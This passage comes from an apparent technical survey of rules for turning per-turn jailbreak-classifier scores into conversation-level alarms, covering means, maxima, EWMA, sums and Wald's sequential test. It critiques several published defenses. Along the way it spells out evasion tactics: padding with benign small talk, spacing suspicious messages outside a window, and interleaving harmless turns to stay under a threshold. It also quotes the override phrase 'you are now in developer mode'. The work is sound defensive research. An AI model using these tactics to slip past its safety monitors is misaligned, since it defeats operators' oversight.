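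The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the maximum also misses a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5. The weighted mean of that conversation is 0.5, while a single score of 0.5 at the end of four turns, with the others clean, gives 0.17. Corll is therefore wrong to say that the two conversations get the same average, and a threshold between 0.17 and 0.5 would separate them. The real weakness of a fixed threshold on the mean is that it ignores duration, although twenty turns at 0.5 are stronger evidence than four.

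A benign opening causes a more serious problem. Suppose *m* benign turns average *b* and every attack turn scores *a*, with *a* above the threshold *h*. After *k* attack turns the mean is (*mb* + *ka*)/(*m* + *k*), which reaches *h* when

*k* ≥ *m* × (*h* − *b*)/(*a* − *h*)

In stream C, *m* = 3, *b* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.28, so *k* must be at least 2.45, and the third attack turn raises the alarm. If the same attack followed 30 benign turns, the mean would not raise the alarm until the 25th attack turn. Recency weighting reduces that to the 18th, but the required number of attack turns still grows in proportion to the length of the benign opening, because the first turn always keeps half the weight of the latest one. An attacker can therefore delay the alarm by starting with small talk. Exponential weighting prevents this because the weight of old turns shrinks toward zero.

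Early in a conversation the mean has the opposite problem, because a single high score can raise a false alarm. The mean of one score is that score, so if the 0.3 in stream A had come at turn 1, the rule would have raised a false alarm immediately. Later the mean of benign scores varies less and false alarms become rare, whereas the maximum has the same chance of a false alarm at every new turn. An operator can wait a few turns before checking the mean, but this delays detection of attacks that start at turn 1.

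### A spike against a small persistent rise

The two rules can differ greatly in power. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, and the log-odds of benign turns are independent and normally distributed. One attack raises the log-odds of a single turn by three standard deviations, and another raises those of every turn by one. Let both rules have a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation, with the monitor checking the mean only at turn 20. A third rule raises an alarm if either of the first two does, with each limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.5% so that the combined rate is at most 1%.

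| Attack | Maximum | Mean | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn raised by 3 standard deviations | 39% | 5% | at least 32% |
| Every turn raised by 1 standard deviation | 20% | 98% | at least 97% |

The maximum needs a threshold 3.3 standard deviations above the benign average, and a turn whose score is raised by one standard deviation rarely reaches it. The mean of 20 turns varies much less than a single turn, so it can detect a persistent rise of that size, but a spike on one turn moves it by only 0.15 standard deviations. Running both rules loses little power against either attack. The figures for the mean are somewhat optimistic, since a monitor that checked it after every turn would need a stricter threshold.

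### Top-k averages and percentiles

Two families of rules lie between these extremes. A top-*k* average is the mean of the *k* highest scores so far. It equals the maximum when *k* = 1 and the running mean when *k* includes every turn. A percentile rule requires a fixed share of turns to score high. The median reaches *h* when at least half of all turns score *h* or more, and the 80th percentile reaches *h* when at least a fifth do.

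| Rule and threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 0.7 | none | 5 | none | none |
| Maximum, 0.35 | none | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Running mean, 0.28 | none | none | 6 | 9 |
| Recency-weighted mean, 0.28 | none | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Top-3 average, 0.35 | none | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Median, 0.28 | none | none | 6 | 8 |

Each entry is the turn at which the rule raises an alarm. The maximum at 0.35 looks best only because stream A is a single quiet conversation whose highest score is 0.3. In the invented score distribution used earlier, 5% of benign turns score above 0.3, and a maximum rule that flagged all of them would raise a false alarm in 40% of ten-turn benign conversations. The recency-weighted mean is also fast because its threshold is low. If the threshold is raised to 0.32, it misses the spike and raises its other two alarms later, at turns 6 and 9, the same as the plain mean.

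With a fixed *k*, a top-*k* average over at least *k* turns can never fall, because a new score either replaces a lower one or changes nothing. Benign turns therefore can't dilute the evidence of an attack, whether they come before or during it. However, false alarms still accumulate as the conversation gets longer, though more slowly than they do with the maximum.

The false-alarm rate is easiest to calculate for a related rule, which flags a conversation at its *k*-th turn above a threshold. If each benign turn has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 20-turn conversation has an 18% chance of at least one crossing, a 1.7% chance of at least two, and a 0.1% chance of at least three. Over 50 turns, the chance of at least two is 8.9%. These figures assume independent turns. Because high scores tend to cluster, requiring a second one reduces false alarms by less than this calculation suggests.

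Percentile rules suffer from dilution. After 40 benign turns, the 80th percentile becomes high only after ten high-scoring turns. These rules also ignore how far a score exceeds the threshold. This protects them against an overconfident scorer, but it also means that scores of 0.36 and 0.95 count the same when the threshold is 0.35.

Direct comparisons of these rules mostly come from related problems, and the best rule varies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of combining token-level information to detect hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) in long answers. Max pooling had the highest average AUC for all three models tested, at both length limits. Its advantage over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points at 256 tokens to 12.1 points at 1,024 with Mistral-Nemo, but was about one point at either limit with the smallest model. The result fits the expectation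 that a mean loses a local signal as the surrounding text grows, but it transfers only loosely to conversations because the networks pool internal token states rather than finished scores.

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, found the opposite. They wanted to detect chatbot replies that reinforce a user's distress without containing toxic language, and calculated a risk score for each token from the probabilities the model assigned to emotional words. On a test set of labeled dialogues, the mean had an AUC of 0.670, a percentile rule 0.652, the minimum 0.641 and a top-*k* average 0.627. Even the minimum did better than the top-*k* average, which suggests that the signal is spread across the reply. The differences are small, and Park and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over existing classifiers to the token scores, not to how they combined them.

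The agent experiment is closer to combining turn scores because it uses one score per step. Naagarajan and Streif chose the maximum because they reasoned that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. When they compared it with other pooling rules, it was not the best on most datasets.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's own formula starts from the maximum and adds points for persistence and variety. It is designed for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and must decide within microseconds, without calling another model. The proxy searches each user message for fixed text patterns (regular expressions) in several categories of suspicious phrasing. Role confusion, such as "you are now in developer mode", has a weight of 0.5, and setting up instructions for later messages has a weight of 0.4. Probing for ways around the rules and false claims of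 authority each have a weight of 0.3. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

The conversation score is then

peak + 0.45 × (share of messages with a match) + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

where the peak is the highest message score. The formula adds a bonus of 0.2 when scores rise strictly over the last three or more messages. Another bonus of 0.7 applies when at least three consecutive pairs of messages are near-repeats, because some attackers simply retry the same request. The proxy limits the total to 1 and blocks the request at 0.7 or more.

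In one of Corll's worked examples, four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with matches in two categories. The peak score contributes 0.5. Half of the messages match, which adds 0.225, and the second category adds 0.15. The total of 0.875 leads to a block. The recency-weighted mean of the same scores is 0.23.

The persistence term depends on the share of messages that match a pattern, so it has its own ceiling. A conversation in which every message matches one pattern of weight 0.3 scores 0.75, whether it has four messages or twenty. Corll objects that the weighted average scores a long attack no higher than a short one. Apart from the bonuses, that objection applies here too.

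Clean messages also lower the share of messages that match. With a single category, the score reaches the threshold only if that share is at least 44% for a weight of 0.5, 67% for 0.4 and 89% for 0.3. A user who adds one harmless message after every three with a weight of 0.3 scores 0.64 and stays below the threshold. Corll sees this as useful protection for benign conversations in which only some messages match.

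The formula doesn't transfer directly to classifier scores because it counts any score above 0 as a match, and a classifier rarely outputs exactly 0. On stream A, the unmodified formula gives the maximum score for persistence and raises a false alarm at turn 4, when the total reaches 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. Counting only scores of at least 0.25 as matches removes that alarm, and the formula then raises alarms on B at turn 5 and on C and D at turn 6. Without the bonus for rising scores, the alarm on D would come at turn 8.

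### How well the formula performed

The formula's power of 90.8% was measured on 588 attacks, and its false-positive rate of 1.20% on 10,066 benign conversations. Corll built all but nine of the attacks by assembling sentences from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, into conversations. Of these, 179 repeat one category, 300 combine several, and 100 begin with benign turns and escalate.

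The formula missed 39 attacks that repeated a single category and 15 that escalated. It therefore caught 78% of the single-category attacks, 85% of the escalating ones and all of the mixed ones, so the overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix of attack types. The 15 escalating attacks opened with benign messages, which reduced the share of messages that matched. Corll attributes the other 39 misses to low category weights, but the formula gives a conversation with a match of weight 0.3 in every message a score of 0.75, which is high enough to block it. Each of those 39 attacks therefore probably included at least one message that didn't match.

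Corll also varied the persistence factor, which is 0.45 in the default formula. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 increased power from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. This jump in power comes from the weights and would not occur with continuous scores. A fully persistent attack in a category weighted 0.3 scores 0.675 with the lower factor and exactly 0.700 with the higher one, so many attacks cross the threshold together.

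Because Corll chose the factor on the same conversations used to calculate the headline figures, those figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The lowest factor Corll tested was 0.15, so the experiment also doesn't show how much the persistence term improves on the peak alone.

The construction of the test set is a larger concern. Corll selected the attack sentences from four of the categories that the patterns search for, so the attacks contain the kind of phrasing the patterns are meant to match. The formula and the weighted average detected no attacks in SafeMTData, where attacks escalate in deliberately innocuous language, or in a set of social-engineering conversations. Corll excluded these results from the main figures as outside the method's scope. When no message matches a pattern, every score is 0, so no rule for combining the scores can detect the attack.

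Most benign conversations came from WildChat, but Corll kept only those in which every turn was marked non-toxic. Live traffic includes users who swear or write violent fiction, and may well trigger more false alarms. The reported precision of 81.5%, the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, also depends on how common attacks were in the test set, where they made up 5.5% of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

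### Running the formula turn by turn

The reported results are based on one verdict per conversation, but a proxy has to decide at every request, when the share of matching messages can differ greatly from its final value. At turn 1, a single match makes the share 100%, so even a pattern of weight 0.3 would score 0.75 and the proxy would block the request.

The proxy in Corll's paper prevents this by waiting, by default, for at least two user messages before it starts scoring. If the second message is clean, the share falls to 50% and the score to 0.525, which is below the threshold. This minimum is not enough for role confusion, because one match in either of the first two messages gives 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725 at turn 2, and the proxy blocks the conversation. If it had waited for a third message and that message was clean, the score would have been 0.65.

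This affects the 60 benign test conversations with a single suspicious message. None triggered an alarm when the formula counted all the messages, but any with an early role-confusion match would have triggered one at turn 2. Checking at every turn catches every alarm that checking only at the last turn would, and may add others, so 1.20% is a lower limit on the conversation false-alarm rate in live use, and 90.8% is a lower limit on power for the same attacks.

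A higher minimum would reduce these early false alarms but delay the response to attacks that begin immediately. Using the number of matches instead of their share would remove the inflated value at the start and let the score keep rising as an attack continues.

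## Sums and exponentially weighted averages

The mean score is 0.5 whether a conversation has four turns at 0.5 or twenty. The most direct way to make duration count is to sum the scores instead of averaging them.

### The plain sum

The plain sum is S_t = S_{t−1} + s_t, starting from S_0 = 0. With a threshold of 2.0, it raises an alarm on stream C at turn 7 and on stream D at turn 8. The sum stays below 2.0 on streams A and B for all ten turns, but it reaches 1.5 on A by turn 10. If A's pattern of scores repeats, the sum crosses 2.0 at turn 14, although nothing about the conversation has changed.

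Raw scores are never negative, so if benign turns average *b*, the sum reaches any threshold *h* after about *h*/*b* turns. Raising the threshold delays both false and true alarms. An operator who wants conversations like A to run for 50 turns without a false alarm needs a threshold above 7.5, and an attack like C then needs about 15 turns scoring 0.5 to reach it. Dividing the sum by *t* stops the growth but gives the running mean again. CUSUM instead subtracts a reference value at every turn and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.

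### Length as a hidden feature

Conversation length distorts test results for a sum even more than for the maximum. Suppose a scorer gives every turn 0.15, regardless of content. If the attacks in a test set last 12 turns and the benign conversations last 6, their sums are 1.8 and 0.9, and any threshold in between separates them perfectly. If the lengths were swapped, the sum would rank every benign conversation above every attack.

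Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) encountered a severe case of this in *PsychoPass*. They generated 7,525 attacks on four language models with Crescendo, a method that opens with a harmless question and builds each request on the model's last reply. Each attack stopped when it succeeded or after eight turns. They converted every message to a vector, so each conversation formed a path through the vector space, and trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the path's shape.

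The AUC was 0.991, and removing the number of turns from the features did not change it. The classifiers then relied on path length, the sum of the distances between consecutive messages. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average and failed ones always took eight, so path length predicted the outcome almost as well as the number of turns had.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and the type of vector. They estimated how much of the original result came from length by assuming that the features are normally distributed and that length is independent of shape, so that the squared separations add. The original AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a separation of 3.35 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.700 corresponds to 0.74, so length accounts for an estimated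 95.1% of the squared separation.

That percentage is rough because the two AUCs describe different attacks. Going by the reported success rates, the shortened set contains nearly all the failed attacks but only about 12% of the successful ones, those that needed six turns or more. Some signal still remained, even in the first two turns alone, where the better classifier had an AUC of 0.609 while Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that judges content, was at chance (0.488).

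The experiment has no benign conversations, so it measures how well one can predict whether an attack will succeed, not how well path features would pick out attackers among ordinary users. The direction of the length effect is also specific to this setup. Failed attacks ran longer, so a plain sum of harm scores would probably have ranked many of them above successful ones. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths, and using the difference to measure how much length distorts the results. This check takes little effort, and evaluations of any rule that accumulates scores should include it.

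### Forgetting old scores

A sum stops growing without limit if it forgets. The sliding-window sum adds only the last *m* scores:

W_t = s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−m+1}

A sum over the last *m* scores can't exceed *m* times the largest score, however long the conversation lasts. The monitor has to store *m* scores, and each score drops out abruptly when it reaches the end of the window. With *m* = 5, a user who spaces suspicious messages five turns apart never has two of them in the window at once.

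A leaky sum forgets gradually. It multiplies the old total by a factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding the new score:

L_t = λ·L_{t−1} + s_t

If every turn scores *a*, the leaky sum levels off at *a*/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.7 and benign scores averaging 0.15, that level is 0.5.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes the new score with the old average:

z_t = (1 − w)·z_{t−1} + w·s_t

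Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Roberts introduced the rule in 1959 as the geometric moving average, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. He designed it for control charts, which factories use to detect shifts in a production process. The average responds faster to a shift in the mean than a chart of single observations because it uses all the earlier data.

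The EWMA and the leaky sum are the same rule on different scales. Dividing the EWMA formula by *w* gives

z_t/w = (1 − w)·(z_{t−1}/w) + s_t

which is a leaky sum with λ = 1 − w and L_t = z_t/w. An EWMA with threshold *h* therefore raises its alarms at exactly the same turns as a leaky sum with threshold *h*/*w*, provided that the leaky sum starts at z_0/w. In practice leaky sums usually start at 0, and that is the only real difference.

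### Noise against delay

Applying the formula repeatedly shows how much each turn counts. The latest score has weight *w*, the one before it w(1 − w), the one before that w(1 − w)², and the starting value keeps (1 − w)^t. A score's influence halves after *k* turns when (1 − w)^k = 1/2, so the half-life is

k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − w)

This comes to 1.9 turns for *w* = 0.3 and 6.6 turns for *w* = 0.1.

A longer memory averages out more noise. If scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance *v* of the EWMA follows the recursion v_t = (1 − w)²·v_{t−1} + w²σ². In the steady state, v_t and v_{t−1} are equal, so *v* is w·σ²/(2 − w) and the standard deviation is σ·√(w/(2 − w)). This is 0.42σ for *w* = 0.3 and 0.23σ for *w* = 0.1. The mean of the last *m* scores has standard deviation σ/√m, which is the same when *m* = (2 − w)/w, so an EWMA with *w* = 0.1 reduces noise as much as a window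 of 19 turns. The documentation for the statistics package SAS also describes EWMA and moving-average charts as similar, with identical long-run limits when the weights match.

The price of a longer memory is delay. Suppose the average sits at the benign level *b* when scores jump to *a*. After *k* attack turns it has reached

z = a − (a − b)(1 − w)^k

and it crosses *h* at the first whole number *k* with

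k ≥ ln[(a − b)/(a − h)] / −ln(1 − w)

For stream C, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. With *w* = 0.3, a starting value of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.35, *k* must be at least 2.75, so the alarm comes on the third attack turn, which is turn 6, a delay of 2 turns. Thirty benign turns at 0.1 before the attack would not change this delay, whereas they delayed the running mean's alarm until the 25th attack turn.

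With *w* = 0.1 and the same threshold, the alarm on C comes at turn 13, the tenth attack turn, if the attack lasts that long. Using the same threshold puts the smaller weight at a disadvantage, because its average is less noisy and can work with a lower one. The threshold of 0.35 is 0.25 above the benign level. Reducing that margin in proportion to the average's standard deviation gives a margin of 0.137 and a threshold of 0.237.

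| Rule and threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, 2.0 | none | none | 7 | 8 |
| Sum of last 3 turns, 1.05 | none | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of last 5 turns, 1.75 | none | none | 7 | 8 |
| EWMA, *w* = 0.3, 0.35 | none | none | 6 | 9 |
| EWMA, *w* = 0.1, 0.35 | none | none | none | none |
| EWMA, *w* = 0.1, 0.237 | none | none | 7 | 9 |

Entries give the turn of the alarm within each ten-turn stream. Stream B comes close to an alarm with *w* = 0.3 because the spike lifts the average to 0.34. With the adjusted threshold, the smaller weight delays the alarm by only one turn on stream C and not at all on stream D.

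Small weights are better for detecting faint, lasting attacks, while large weights suit abrupt, obvious ones. Like other weighted averages, an EWMA can't exceed the largest score (or its starting value, if that is higher). If a conversation's scores stay at 0.3, its EWMA therefore never reaches 0.35, but it reaches 0.237 after eleven turns.

The formula assumes that scores are independent, but real scores tend to cluster. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that, across 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations, risk factors for psychological harm tended to recur from one reply to the next. Some of that clustering may occur only because certain conversations are riskier throughout, but either way the average varies more than the formula predicts.

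If neighboring scores have correlation φ, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of φ with each further turn, the variance of the EWMA is [1 + (1 − w)φ]/[1 − (1 − w)φ] times its value for independent scores. With *w* = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 44% larger, so a threshold based on the independent formula produces too many false alarms. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* describes this problem for the control charts used in statistical process control (SPC). Measuring the EWMA's spread on benign conversations is safer than using the formula.

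### The first few turns

The starting value of an exponentially weighted average soon stops mattering in a factory control chart, which runs for thousands of observations, but it may matter for an entire conversation. After four turns, the median length in Hu and colleagues' test set, the starting value still has a weight of 24% with *w* = 0.3 and 66% with *w* = 0.1.

If an attack scores 0.5 on every turn, with *w* = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.35, an EWMA that starts at 0.1 raises an alarm at turn 3, and one that starts at 0 raises it at turn 4. Starting the average at the first score gives an alarm at turn 1, but then one odd opening message sets off a false alarm, as it does with the running mean. Starting at the average benign score is a reasonable compromise.

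The threshold can also vary with time. The EWMA has had little time to move early in a conversation, so its standard deviation at turn *t* is √(1 − (1 − w)^(2t)) times the steady-state value. Control charts often use limits that start narrow and widen to match. With *w* = 0.1 and a final threshold of 0.237, the limit is 0.16 at turn 1 and 0.19 at turn 3, and the attack at 0.5 triggers an alarm at turn 3 instead of turn 4. The narrower limits also cause more false alarms in the opening turns, so they are useful mainly when many attacks start immediately.

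### History in a turn-level defense

*THRD* combines evidence over turns with a formula that resembles these rules but isn't one of them. If *R* is the rating of the latest request, from 1 to 5, the score for the turn is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

where Ω combines the previous turn's yes-or-no judgments of the whole conversation and of the model's reply. The discount on history depends on how risky the current request looks. History counts in full when *R* is 1, by half when *R* is 3, and not at all when *R* is 5. Contrary to the description in *Cognitive Firewall*, the age of the evidence doesn't enter the formula.

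The defense adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. The penalty is meant for escalation, but it also applies when the score is flat, so a benign conversation with the same rating at every turn is penalized from turn 3. The defense refuses to answer when the score is above 3.5, and after one refusal it refuses every later request.

F doesn't include its own previous value, so the formula itself carries nothing over from earlier turns. Earlier turns affect F through the component that rereads the whole conversation. The ablations in *THRD*, which remove one part at a time, are consistent with this interpretation. They use Llama-3-8B under X-Teaming, an attack in which several models plan the conversation together.

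| Version of the defense | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.59% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.15% |
| Without the check on replies | 17.07% |
| Without the rating of the latest request | 25.37% |
| Without the judgment of the whole conversation | 26.07% |
| Rating of the latest request only | 33.30% |

Changing the formula had far less effect. Seven versions, including one that did not discount earlier turns, kept attack success below 2% on two models under a different attack. So the result is good evidence for judging the conversation as a whole, but gives little evidence about how best to combine turn scores.

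It also provides little evidence about false alarms. The refusal rates on harmless requests, 12.4% for one model and 18.8% for the other, come from XSTest, a collection of single prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. A single prompt has no history, so neither Ω nor the penalty applies. No test measured how often the cross-turn part would stop a long benign conversation, and each such mistake would be serious because the refusal is permanent.

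### Averages over tokens

Most published work on exponentially weighted harm scores applies them to tokens within a text, a much finer scale than turns. The scores usually come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations at each token. Probes need almost no extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, but their output is noisy from token to token.

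*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model while it writes its reply. At every token, it measures how much closer the model's activations are to those for malicious instructions than to those for benign ones. It smooths this number over a window of eight tokens, averages it over eight layers, and feeds the result into an EWMA with *w* = 0.2 and a starting value of 0. If the EWMA stays at or above the threshold for three consecutive tokens, *TrajGuard* pauses the reply, and the model itself judges whether the text so far is harmful. If the model judges it safe, the EWMA resets to 0 and the reply continues.

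The persistence condition filters out brief excursions but delays the alarm by at least two steps. That delay is trivial in a reply of 128 tokens, but it would be serious if each step were a turn. Requiring three consecutive turns above 0.35 would move the EWMA's alarm on stream C from turn 6 to turn 8.

Liu and colleagues varied the window and the persistence condition separately on Vicuna-7B, one of their test models. The false-positive rates are increases over the undefended model's rate.

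| Setting | Attacks that succeed | Added false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 4 tokens | 7% | 2.4% |
| Window of 8 tokens (default) | 5% | 1.5% |
| Window of 12 tokens | 3% | 1.3% |
| 1 token above the threshold | 2% | 8.9% |
| 3 consecutive tokens (default) | 5% | 1.5% |
| 5 consecutive tokens | 10% | 0.8% |

Requiring persistence reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The longer window reduced both, and Liu and colleagues kept the eight-token window only to react sooner. They held the EWMA weight fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what the EWMA adds to a score that a window has already smoothed.

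The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on benign text, chosen to keep false positives at or below 0.5%. But that limit applies to each token, and if crossings were independent, a benign reply of 128 tokens would have a 47% chance of at least one. Smoothing and persistence help, but the monitor still called the judge 0.06 times per query on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on the sensitive-sounding prompts of XSTest. The complete system's low false-positive rate is mostly due to the judge, since removing it raised the rate on benign prompts by 18.4 percentage points.

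Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published their experience with probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a probe on the average of its log-odds over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray token could not cause a whole text to be flagged. In use, they replaced the window with an EWMA because it stores one number instead of sixteen. They also changed the training objective to focus on the tokens the probe scored as most likely harmful. Otherwise, a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful text would have counted as an error. Each change alone lowered the success rate of recorded jailbreaks, and the two together lowered it most.

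In a trial on a month of real traffic, the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. This rate reflects more than the EWMA, because the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and the final decision combined the two.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares ways of combining token scores. Its probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google DeepMind model. One version takes the mean over all tokens, and another takes the highest value of an EWMA with *w* = 0.5. The probe selected for further experiments takes the highest of many ten-token averages, but it also learns which tokens to weight, so its advantage doesn't come from the averaging alone.

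| Error rate | Mean | Highest EWMA | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks, multi-turn | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% |
| False alarms, short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, very long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% |
| False alarms, multi-turn | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% |

The very long benign prompts are ordinary coding requests with whole repositories attached, and they average more than 900,000 tokens. In texts that long, a harmful request barely changes the mean. The EWMA detects it, but its maximum is taken over hundreds of thousands of values, any of which can cross the threshold by accident, so false alarms rise from 1% to almost 14%.

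The multi-turn false alarms come from a small set of conversations, apparently 61, that experts designed to look like the start of an attack. Kramár and colleagues also chose every threshold on short prompts. A higher threshold would have given the EWMA fewer false alarms and more misses, so the table doesn't show whether the EWMA distinguishes multi-turn attacks from harmless conversations better than the mean does.

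None of these averages carries evidence from one turn to the next. The half-life is one token with *w* = 0.5 and about three with *w* = 0.2, so by the end of a sentence, the previous sentence has almost no weight. Earlier turns can affect the result only through the activations, which depend on the preceding text. The weights that work for tokens therefore can't be used to choose weights for turns.

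A token-level average can produce the score s_t for each turn, and a turn-level rule can then combine those scores. If s_t is the highest token average in the turn, however, long messages will tend to score higher than short ones. The operator then has to estimate the benign level from messages of realistic length, because pasting in long documents would otherwise look like a slow attack.

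## The sequential probability ratio test

A running sum of log-likelihood ratios, unlike one of raw scores, does not keep growing throughout a long benign conversation. Abraham Wald based the best-known sequential test on this sum. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, he developed it in 1943 for munitions inspectors, who had to decide whether a batch of shells met specifications while testing as few as possible.

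### Three decisions after every turn

Wald (1945) published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, a sequential test in his sense either accepts the hypothesis being tested, rejects it or takes another observation. For a monitor, the hypothesis is that the conversation is benign, and the statistic is

S_t = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_t

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches an upper boundary *U*. When S_t falls to a negative lower boundary *L*, the monitor clears the conversation and stops checking it. While S_t is between the boundaries, the monitor waits for the next turn.

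The boundaries follow from the error rates the operator will accept. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, which is 1 minus the power. Every sequence of scores that ends in an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at least e^U, so it is at least e^U times as probable under an attack as under benign use. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences gives 1 − β under an attack and α under benign use, so

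1 − β ≥ e^U × α

The same argument for sequences that end in clearance gives

β ≤ e^L × (1 − α)

If the sum always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities, and solving them gives Wald's boundaries:

U = log((1 − β)/α) and L = log(β/(1 − α))

For α = 1% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 4.50 and −2.29. The formulas are approximate because the last increment usually carries the sum past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. The error is mostly on the safe side. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves bounds that, for these boundaries, limit the false-alarm rate to 1.1% and the miss rate to 10.1%, however large the overshoot.

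The formulas don't include the score distributions, so a better scorer makes the sum reach the boundaries sooner without moving them. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* points out that the two inequalities don't require independent turns. When turns are dependent, however, the monitor must use the joint likelihood ratio of the whole sequence. If it adds per-turn ratios instead, the inequalities no longer apply, and TU Berlin warns that errors can be orders of magnitude above their targets. The novelist with the crime plot, for example, would trigger an alarm at turn 3.

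Adding the outputs of several scorers for the same turn carries a similar risk. In the chatbot replies analyzed in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, different risk factors appeared together in one reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their separate rates would predict, so a sum that treated them as independent would probably count some evidence twice.

### How many turns the test needs

The average length of the test comes from Wald's identity: the expected value of the sum when the test stops equals the drift times the expected number of turns. Under an attack, the sum ends near *U* with probability 1 − β and near *L* with probability β, so the average number of turns is approximately

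[(1 − β)U + βL] / drift

Suppose that scores, converted to log-odds, are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of turn, and that attack turns average *d* standard deviations above benign ones. A turn that lies *x* standard deviations above the benign average then has the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ = d·x − d²/2

The drift is +d²/2 on attack turns and −d²/2 on benign turns. With *d* = 1 and the boundaries above, the numerator is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82, and dividing by 0.5 gives 7.6 turns. Halving *d* cuts the drift to a quarter, so the test takes four times as long.

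| Attack scores above benign by | Average turns, attack | Average turns, benign | Turns for a fixed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 7.6 | 4.4 | 13 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31 | 18 | 52 |

Overshoot makes the true averages somewhat longer and the error rates lower than their targets. At one standard deviation, the test takes an average of about nine turns to reach a decision when the conversation is an attack.

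The last column gives the length of a test with the same error rates that decides only once, after a number of turns chosen in advance. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much shorter a sequential test is on average in the idealized case where evidence arrives continuously and there is no overshoot. When the two error rates are equal, the reduction is always between 36% and 75%. It is 51% for error rates of 5% and 58% for 1%, but reaches 70% only at error rates of about 2 in 10 million. Unequal error rates make the reduction smaller for whichever hypothesis takes longer to decide, which is why the attack column shows a reduction of only 41%.

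Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates at least as low as the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong, since one might expect that a test could decide faster on attacks by taking longer on benign conversations.

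The theorem assumes independent observations that all come from one of two known distributions. Real attacks vary in strength, and an attack between the two assumed levels can be hard for the test to classify. If the operator designs the test for *d* = 1 and the attack raises scores by only half a standard deviation, the sum has zero drift. It then moves up and down at random until it hits a boundary, and because the lower one is closer, the monitor classifies the attack as benign about two times in three. A weaker attack gives the sum a negative drift, as benign conversation does.

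### Attacks shorter than the test

An average of 7.6 turns is longer than most attacks in research datasets. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, groups its attacks by the number of turns they needed to succeed, from two to six. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) contains 100 test conversations, each with four user messages, in which the risk depends on earlier messages. The successful Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar generated took 3.3 turns on average.

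In a five-turn attack with *d* = 1, the sum reaches 4.50 only about 20% of the time. With *d* = 0.5, it does so about three times in 10,000. These rates are low partly because most of the false alarms the rule permits occur in longer conversations. But by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule that uses the same five scores at a 1% false-alarm rate can detect more than 46% of attacks with *d* = 1 or 11% with *d* = 0.5. To catch 90% of five-turn attacks at that rate, the scorer would have to place attack turns, on average, at least 1.6 standard deviations above benign ones.

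Capping the number of turns and forcing a decision doesn't solve this. TU Berlin describes a truncated version of the test that compares the sum with 0 at the cap. Truncation usually has a negligible effect on error rates if the cap is at least twice the average length under an attack, or about 15 turns here. With a cap of five turns, the forced decision would flag about 13% of benign conversations.

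### Conversations that turn harmful later

TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* points out that Wald's test also assumes the hypothesis is fixed before the experiment begins. That is reasonable for a batch of shells, but a user can ask about recipes for seven turns and start an attack at turn 8. If the monitor cleared the conversation at turn 3, it will not score the attack.

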